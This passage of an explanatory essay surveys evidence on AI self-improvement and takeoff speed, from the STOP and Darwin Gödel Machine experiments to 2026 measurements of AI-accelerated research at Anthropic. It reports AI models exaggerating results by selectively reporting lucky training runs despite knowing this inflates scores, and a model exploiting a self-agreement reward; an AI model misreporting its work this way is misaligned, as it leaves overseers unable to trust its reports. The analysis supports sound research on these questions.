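A selection effect creates a deeper uncertainty. Intelligent observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so people would see a success on their own planet even if nearly all others had failed. If only one in a billion planets with simple animals produces intelligence, repeating the process would take about a billion attempts on average, increasing the computation required from 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁵⁰. Standish cites work by Robin Hanson suggesting that the timing of major steps in the history of life fits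 an extremely rare process better than an inevitable one.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that some evidence is less affected by this problem. Octopuses and crows are good at solving problems, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, when the ancestors we shared had much simpler brains. Human existence didn't depend on either animal becoming clever, so their intelligence suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable one without extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't show how hard the earlier steps were, or how hard the final step was from clever animals to people who can design machines.

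An engineer doesn't have to start from scratch or mutate code blindly. Some recent systems still use selection to decide which programs to keep, but a language model proposes the changes, so people's existing knowledge of programming guides the search.

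## What have self-improving AI systems shown about the ability needed to start?

Most self-improving systems built since 2023 share a simple design. A loop of ordinary code shows a language model a program and asks for a better version. The loop runs the candidates on some tests, keeps the best and repeats. Often the program is the system's own scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code that let a language model carry out tasks. (Many papers call this a harness.)

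The loop can fit on a page, but the model it calls has billions of weights, and its training text covers much of what people know about programming. These experiments are therefore not evidence that a self-improving AI could start as a short program. They can give some evidence about the ability needed, because researchers can run the same loop with different models and see which ones make progress.

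### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran the first direct test of this kind. They wrote a short program called an improver, which takes a solution s, a scoring function u and a language model L, and returns a solution that should score higher:

s′ = I(u, s, L).

The first improver, I₀, asks the model for several new versions of s and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is itself a program, so it can also work on its own code, provided there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average score û of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of practice tasks. Each improver then writes its successor:

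Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The practice task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string is labelled according to whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd, and some labels are wrong. A solution has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on fresh puzzles started at about 61 per cent and rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used well-known search methods, such as keeping several good solutions and developing each of them. One improved version also did better than I₀ on five tasks that weren't used in its development. The score rose from 21 to 75 per cent on a task about satisfying logical formulas, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 on another.

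Average performance fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3 per cent or more. GPT-3.5 had begun slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65 per cent, so difficulty with the puzzle itself does not explain its poor results. Its ideas for better improvers were mostly reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong. For example, it proposed replacing random pieces of text in a program, which did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver. Weak programming skill explains these failures at least as well as a lack of self-knowledge, which is the obstacle suggested by the proposed introspection threshold.

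The results suggest a threshold somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but its position depends partly on how the improvement loop is designed. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite carries over into every later version. Since about one run in eight succeeded with GPT-3.5, a loop that kept many improvers and discarded the failures might have made progress with that model, though it would have used more compute. Zelikman and colleagues also suggest that better scaffolds and larger budgets could overcome some of the limits of weaker models. They don't call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

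They also had to design their scoring function carefully. An early version gave one program an accuracy of over 1,000 per cent because the program returned its predictions in an unexpected format.

### Models that mark their own answers

STOP relies on a scoring function that people wrote. A more independent system would judge its own work, and *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models of different sizes can do this. Each model answered every question 128 times and rated its own answers. The researchers then discarded the answers with low ratings. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of the full set. If the gap is positive, the model can improve by training on the remaining answers.

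A simple calculation shows what a positive gap requires. Suppose a fraction p of the answers are right, and the model accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

which is higher than p whenever a is greater than b. So a model that is usually wrong can still improve, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The gain will be smaller, though. With a at 0.7 and b at 0.5, filtering raises an accuracy of 31 per cent to 39, but it raises 8 per cent only to about 11.

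On school mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found that larger models achieved a larger share of the improvement available to them. When models checked answers by reasoning in writing before giving a score, this share rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. The smallest models, including two with half a billion parameters, failed to improve with almost every method. The researchers concluded that small models cannot improve themselves because they lack the minimum reasoning and instruction-following ability needed.

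Their own data contain an exception, in which the models only labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers used the probability of the label "correct" as the rating. With this method, a model with half a billion parameters gained 3.4 percentage points, more than the 2.4 gained by a model with 72 billion. The small model could evidently tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not by writing out its reasoning.

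The type of task also matters. On trivia questions, no model tested gained even one point, probably because checking a remembered fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, only models with about 70 billion parameters gained much, one of which improved from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent. The smaller models couldn't reliably check a finished sudoku, although this is easy for a person.

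Newer small models have done better. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 models on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The models trained on their own verdicts, without the true answers. The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent, while the 4-billion-parameter model went from 31.0 to 40.7 per cent. With several rounds of criticism and revision, the 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8 per cent, almost the same as the 53.6 per cent it reached by training on true answers.

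Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs an accuracy of about 30 per cent on these puzzles before its verdicts do more good than harm. But their comparison included no model between 7.8 and 31.0 per cent, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. The threshold also probably does not correspond to one level of general ability, because a model's accuracy depends heavily on the puzzle. The model with 4 billion parameters solved 62 per cent of the puzzles with two or three people but only 10 per cent of those with six to eight.

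More capable models did not keep improving for longer by marking their own answers. Song and colleagues repeated the process with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and for all of them the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, so feedback gain was well below 1 at every size. The models' answers also became less varied, and on some questions they stopped producing correct answers that they had occasionally given before. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 technical overview, describes experiments in which a model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. It improved at first, but with longer training it learned to exploit the reward and its performance suddenly collapsed.

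### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Tests from outside avoid this problem, and the best-known system that uses them to rewrite itself is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the original Gödel machine's demand for proof with tests on programming tasks. The starting agent was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two tools: one ran commands and the other edited files. Each step then went as follows:

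1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent can be chosen.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

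After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software, up from 20 per cent at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Useful changes included more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best result.

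When the researchers used the original agent to make every modification, progress slowed early. It continued for longer when improved agents made the modifications, so the process was recursive in that earlier improvements helped to produce later ones. The archive also mattered, because the line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

Some of the gain came from selection, since picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate progress. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to choose agents, but only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The improvements still carried over to other settings. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. When the researchers replaced that agent's language model with the newer Claude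 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent with the same model.

A more serious doubt is whether such systems find better designs or only ways to make more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 89 command-line tasks, giving each the same budget of five attempts or rounds. The table shows average results for three models when the system could use the tasks' own tests.

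| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 67.6% |
| Evolved scaffold, one attempt | 69.7% |
| Evolved scaffold, best of five attempts | 79.0% |
| Original scaffold, best of five independent attempts | 82.0% |
| Original scaffold, up to five attempts, each building on the last | 87.1% |

Evolving the scaffold raised the score by about two points, while trying again raised it far more. Without the tests, the evolved scaffold did slightly worse than the original. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) similarly finds that extra attempts, or overfitting to the benchmark, explain a large share of the gains in many settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine's success on a second benchmark is good evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't rule out extra attempts as the explanation, because they would help on any benchmark.

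Wang and colleagues tested a different system for only five rounds, so their results don't rule out that the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 steps achieved more. They also found that changing the scaffold clearly helped on ARC-AGI-3, a set of long games whose rules the player has to work out. Systems that revised their scaffold for each game scored 80 per cent higher than systems that only revised their play. The games give detailed feedback and are unlike most of what a model has seen in training, so a new scaffold can add more.

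### AlphaEvolve and the systems that followed

The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its language model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which also appeared in May 2025, came a little closer to doing so. Its Gemini models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. AlphaEvolve made part of the code for training Gemini itself 23 per cent faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

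This is a real case of an AI system speeding up the production of its successor, but it resembles Yampolskiy's compiler. Faster training makes the next Gemini better at finding speedups only if Google uses the saving to train it for longer, and 1 per cent more training would make very little difference. The feedback gain from this one improvement must have been close to zero. Many such improvements could still add up, especially if some changed what a model learns and not just how fast.

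Later systems have extended the approach. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how different agents handled the same task and combines their useful features. Limited to 24 rewrites and 200 test runs, it scored 41.7 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, scored 40.0. The difference is too small to mean much with so few tests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its scaffold while working on a task instead of in a separate run beforehand. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), one agent updates both the scaffold and the weights of another.

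| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Who supplies the test | Where the gains stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver's code | The language model | The researchers | Reported gains cover three rounds |
| Training on self-marked answers | The model's weights | The questions and the checking method | The model | After two or three rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and code | The language model and the rules for choosing agents | Public benchmarks | Unknown, since runs ended after 80 steps |
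| AlphaEvolve | A chosen program | The language model and the evaluator | Engineers | Depends on the program |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model | A set of coding tasks | Unknown, since the run ended after 24 rewrites |

In the survey by Chen and colleagues, nearly all the systems improve against a fixed test, and self-modifying agents usually change only one component. Two exceptions also change the test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops its evaluators along with its agents, and in Escher-Loop, optimizer agents improve themselves and other agents on a benchmark that keeps changing. A fixed test eventually becomes too easy, so a system that improves for long will need a test that changes. But a rising score on a changing test may only mean that the test has become easier, which makes progress harder to confirm.

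Chen and colleagues also describe a problem they call "scientific amnesia". When developers train a model repeatedly, the model may retain what it learned in each round while nothing records how to run the next round better. This falls short of recursive self-improvement because the process that improves the model does not itself improve.

### Research without a ready-made test

Models do best at AI research when they have a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, all using measures of success that people had already chosen. In one case, agents sped up the training of a small language model. In another, they improved the scaffold of an automated research agent, which is close to the task a self-improving AI faces.

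Two experiments in 2026 gave agents less direction. In the first, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of training language models. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that each model received 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, the method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for this, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance.

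Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the luckiest ones, although they had written in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's method also seems to have come from earlier work it had access to. In a self-improving system, errors like these would lead each version to build on improvements that didn't exist.

Knowing the human method was not enough to match it, because the method was also difficult to carry out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried it, got several poor results and gave up.

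The comparison is demanding because published methods are selected for success, and many human projects with the same budget would also fail to match this one. It also covers only one task. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have done, so the result describes the models of mid-2026 rather than a lasting limit.

In the second experiment, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two research papers that were not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. It did all the engineering without help. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission and rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

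The agents chose directions similar to those of the human researchers, but tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half the money. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text when they should have redesigned the experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

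The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own views on how to answer the questions, which may have made them harsher. But the agents' own automated reviews had never recommended acceptance either. The agents had the technical skill to run experiments and received accurate criticism, yet didn't recognise when to abandon an approach. A loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's makes that decision for the model by testing every version and keeping an archive of alternatives. Where no such test exists, the model needs enough judgement to replace it. (How much AI already speeds up research inside companies, where people supply much of this judgement, is a different measurement.)

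### Is there a minimum size or ability?

If improving a scaffold required a minimum model size, small models should propose worse changes than large ones. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* by separating two jobs that most experiments combine. One model studied records of earlier attempts and wrote changes to the scaffold, and another used the new scaffold to do the tasks. The researchers tried seven models in the first job and six in the second.

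Model size made little difference to the quality of the changes. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst models' changes differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. On a benchmark of practical skills, changes written by the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, raised scores by 3.8 points, while those written by Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 2.3. In one case the researchers examined closely, the two models had written essentially the same procedure.

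Using the changes was harder. These were the largest gains on SWE-bench Verified for three of the models that did the tasks:

| Model doing the tasks | Gain from the improved scaffold |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 probably gained little because it could already solve most of the benchmark. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve, but it opened the new instructions only about a quarter of the time, compared with about 96 per cent for strong models. When it opened them, it often stopped following them partway through a long task. A self-improving system has to use the same model to write changes and to use them, so a weak model may write good changes but fail to benefit from them.

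STOP got worse with Mixtral, even though Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, five times as many as Qwen3.5-9B. The later experiments used different tasks and simpler kinds of change, so they don't show that Qwen3.5-9B would succeed at STOP. But they do make a fixed minimum size implausible.

Ability matters more than size, and the ability needed includes more than programming skill. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* experiments compared two models that were about equally good at coding. The larger one specialised in code, but the smaller one was better at general reasoning and produced the better self-improving agent. This is probably because improvement begins with working out why an attempt failed, and a model that gets the cause wrong will make the wrong change even if it codes well.

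These requirements are real, but each can be met from outside the model. An automatic test can replace a model's judgement of its own answers, a stronger model can write the changes, and an archive of earlier versions lets the loop recover from bad rewrites. The minimum starting ability therefore depends on how much of the work the loop and its designers do, and with a lot of help it is well below human level. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own code even though its first agent failed four out of five ordinary software maintenance tasks.

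In most of these experiments, improvement could not have continued for long after it started, because the language models were frozen and the systems could gain only what a better scaffold can get out of the same model. When gains levelled off, the cause may have been the frozen model, the test or the budget. A more informative experiment would run the same loop with weak and strong models, let each system retrain its own weights, and use outside tests that don't run out of difficult tasks. It would then compare the models' feedback gain over many rounds, because a large first improvement doesn't show that the next one will be larger.

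## Could a fast takeoff begin below human-level intelligence?

An AI system can be far above human level at one kind of work and far below it at another, so the answer depends on which kind of work we compare. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades. Genewein and colleagues mention a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

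That same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it had completed 41.3 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. The projects are real freelance jobs, and the best agent completed only 2.5 per cent of them when the index appeared in October 2025. No single person could do all of them either, because they come from many professions. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, uses a harder test, which no system has passed. An AI would have to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

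A self-improving AI doesn't need most of these skills. If it is good enough at AI research, it could start a takeoff while still below human level in general ability. It is harder to say whether a takeoff could start with a system that is also worse than people at AI research. Ability within AI research is uneven too. In Epoch AI's test, models could run experiments on new training methods, but the methods they came up with were poor. An AI that is weak at research can make up for some bad ideas by working quickly and in thousands of copies, provided that testing the ideas takes few resources. AI may therefore have a large effect on research well before it can do all of it. In a May review, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility when it argued that its risks were low.

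### Yudkowsky's sudden start

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on a shared blog about whether one AI could improve itself quickly enough to outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. They called this rapid self-improvement "foom", which *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines as a rise from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours.

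Yudkowsky's seed program doesn't have to be a well-rounded mind. People did not evolve to read machine code, and they can't edit their own neurons. In early writings, Yudkowsky proposed giving the program a sense for code, comparable to human sight. With this sense, the program might be better than its programmers at redesigning itself and worse than them at almost everything else.

He expected the change to be sudden because feedback behaves differently on either side of a threshold. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Extra layers made only a modest difference until each generation of neutrons was, on average, 1.0006 times as large as the one before. Activity then doubled about every two minutes without anyone adding more uranium.

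The reactor also shows that the speed of growth depends heavily on how long each round takes. A margin of 0.06 per cent was enough because a generation of neutrons took only about a tenth of a second on average. If each generation of AI took three months, improvements growing by the same margin would take about 290 years to double in size.

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky described how rounds of self-improvement could get shorter. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, and the infinite series takes four years in total.

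The way companies build AI today doesn't fit this picture well. A neural network's ability is in billions of weights, which neither the network nor anyone else can read and edit like ordinary code. To test a new design at full scale, a company has to train a successor, which can take months however fast the researchers think. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that a system could leave its weights alone and improve its tools and the training code, which is short. It could test many changes in small training runs. This would speed up part of each round of improvement, but results from small runs don't always hold for large ones, so the company would still have to pay for the large run and wait for it.

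### Hanson's case for accumulated content

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses a set of tools to improve those same tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often help improve one another, but these bursts of mutual improvement usually fade quickly. Hanson counted at most three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

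The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate video conferencing, hypertext and shared documents. But it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

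Hanson took the same view of minds. After Eurisko, Lenat had turned to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson defended the reasoning behind it, which was that an AI's power comes mostly from knowing a great many things and that a clever architecture can't substitute for this knowledge. If so, a small program can't pull far ahead of everyone else, because the knowledge it lacks is spread across the whole world.

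Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change their users' brains, so little of what the team produced made the team more productive. He thought an AI's output would feed back into the AI much more directly. Hanson said he did not see why AIs would build up a greater advantage than human teams with good tools.

Language models have since partly supported both of them. Their training code is short and their training text is enormous, which fits Hanson's claim that content matters more than architecture. But a company can train one model on much of the world's written content in a few months, which Hanson's picture of slow accumulation did not suggest. His argument works well against a small program in a closed system but less well against one that can read the internet, although that program would still lack any knowledge nobody has written down.

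Hanson also wrote that the winner of a technological race tends to gain a larger lead when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and a smaller one when competitors can copy one another or share standards. He thought farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier innovations because information about them leaked.

### Christiano's gradual acceleration

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, set out the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it. A system that makes researchers 10 per cent faster is easier to build than one that makes them ten times faster, and companies will use the weaker system as soon as it is worth the cost. By the time the stronger one arrives, AI progress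 will already be fast, and earlier systems will have found many of the easy improvements.

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be obvious to everyone.

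On this view, self-improvement begins below human level, but the first systems to do it add only a little to what human researchers achieve. The fastest growth comes later, after a period of acceleration that everyone can see.

Human evolution is the usual counterexample to gradual progress. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and a fairly small change in the brain led to science and industry. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, so there was no pressure for that ability to improve step by step. AI companies, however, are trying to make their systems useful, and they will turn each partial advance into a product. His reply is good as long as partial advances are useful.

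A gradual takeoff could still be fast, because AI might pass through every intermediate level of ability but spend only a few weeks at each. A warning period is likely according to Christiano's argument, but its length depends on how quickly each generation of AI can build the next.

### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes thinks partial advances may not be useful, at least in the kind of AI that worries him. He expects that language models will never reach superintelligence. In his view, they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has and researchers have yet to discover.

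His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units and starting from random connections. The genome that specifies it is fairly small. With this one design, unmodified, humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. An AI based on the same principles could learn a new field by itself, as people do, without anyone adapting it to each task.

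Byrnes presents all of his numbers here as guesses. Such a system might need only one consumer gaming processor to train from scratch and run at human speed, and it might go from random connections to adult ability in a couple of weeks. Once the method first looks relevant to general intelligence, another 0 to 30 person-years of research might be enough to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for that stage. Byrnes expects it to take no more than about two years of calendar time, and he wouldn't rule out a single training run that covers this whole stage within a week.

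He expects such a short gap because this kind of AI would work things out for itself instead of imitating people. Language models quickly acquire a lot of human ability by learning to reproduce human text, but it is less clear how they can go far beyond that ability. A system that has to work everything out, as AlphaZero did with chess, spends most of its development below human level, and there is no special reason for its progress to stop once it reaches that level.

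This would be a fast takeoff from below human level, but it would not depend on recursive self-improvement. The system would become more capable by learning, using the same algorithm throughout. Self-improvement could speed up the last part of this process, but Byrnes thinks that a system able to do excellent AI research would already be excellent at everything else.

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes admits that such breakthroughs are rare, but points out that luggage makers took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to resolve despite a million-dollar prize. The fact that a simple solution can take a long time to find doesn't make it likely that one exists in this case.

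Another objection is that even a simple idea can take years to make work. A short guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed years of experiments and far more computing power to get from the first such models to the current ones. Byrnes replies that those improvements depended on data and computing power, and that brain-like AI would need much less of both, but this lower requirement is part of what he is trying to establish. Developers could also combine the new method with existing language models or train it partly by imitation, which would make early versions useful and the rise in capability more gradual.

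In his best argument against gradualism, Byrnes challenges gradualists to name the bottleneck. Brain-like AI could have more neurons than a person, run faster, and exist in many copies. Gradualists reply that developers would use these advantages before AI reaches human level, to make up for its other weaknesses. Byrnes answers that something must then be holding the AI back that is slow to fix but still allows impressive results along the way. He can't think of such a bottleneck. However, people often fail to foresee bottlenecks in a technology that doesn't exist yet, so this is weak evidence that there wouldn't be one.

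### Chalmers's induction and Thorstad's doubts

Chalmers gave the idea of an intelligence explosion a more formal structure in 2010. With an illustrative step of 10 per cent, the argument goes as follows:

1. People will build an AI that is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are.
2. Greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. An AI that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can therefore build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.
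3. Unless something prevents it, each AI will do so, and the series will eventually go as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

An AI that starts at human level and becomes 10 per cent more intelligent with each step would be a thousand times as intelligent as a person after 73 steps, if "a thousand times as intelligent" means anything. Those steps would take about 17 months at a week each, or more than 36 years at six months each. The induction doesn't establish how long a step takes, so by itself it doesn't imply a fast takeoff.

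The proportionality argument also doesn't cover a start below human level, since the first AI in its series is already above that level. If the proportionality premise held at every level, a chimpanzee should be able to design a slightly more intelligent chimpanzee. As Hall noted, chimpanzees will never do this. The premise must therefore fail somewhere below human level, and a seed program that starts below human level would need some other advantage, such as being able to read and test its own code.

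In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad is willing to assume that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. Growth of 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to multiply a quantity by a thousand, and even doubling every two years takes twenty. In Nick Bostrom's model, intelligence rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad says that such a claim needs strong evidence, particularly since the growth has to continue through many orders of magnitude. A 1960 model fitted the history of world population well but predicted that the population, now about 8 billion, would become infinite by 2026.

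He expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one. In the chip industry, progress per researcher fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

This challenges Chalmers's second step. For an AI that is 10 per cent better at design, the next 10 per cent may be 20 per cent harder to achieve. Thorstad also questions whether intelligence rises in proportion to the resources used. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 33-million-fold in fifty years, but it is hard to say in what sense machines would then be 33 million times as intelligent.

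The chip industry can also support the other side, because chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate while research became eighteen times harder. Companies managed this by putting more resources into research, and an increase of 7 per cent a year would have been enough to offset the growing difficulty. AI systems that do research could increase the supply of researchers much faster than that. Thorstad acknowledges that AI may have many advantages as a researcher, but says his point concerns what a fixed amount of research produces. Whether growth speeds up therefore depends on whether the supply of research rises faster than the difficulty of finding the next idea. We can't settle this from historical rates of difficulty alone, but AI companies have begun to measure the result.

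### What AI companies measured in 2026

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

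The public estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. The table's figures come from summaries in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Its 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
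| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively thinks that AI assistance causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, so it is keeping its best improvements private, as UberTool would.

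A twofold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on it grows by 2.5, and better algorithms contribute a factor of 3. If only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and gets a factor of 2 to 3. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, then uses a simple model in which

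progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With computing power fixed, tripling this progress takes nine times as much labour. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra suggests the real figure may be about ten, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, which others dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting the effect of that computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's progress also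 roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that speed-up. Anthropic's speed-up, a year later, may have come from the same kind of training. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models seemed to account for the acceleration it saw in three of four measures of ability.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's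 Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not claim to have observed the full effect in current models.

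Evidence from other companies is less consistent. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, the laboratory's internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But The News International covered an interview in late November in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The laboratory may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been using the term broadly. Either way, a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

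OpenAI published a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before it gets any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

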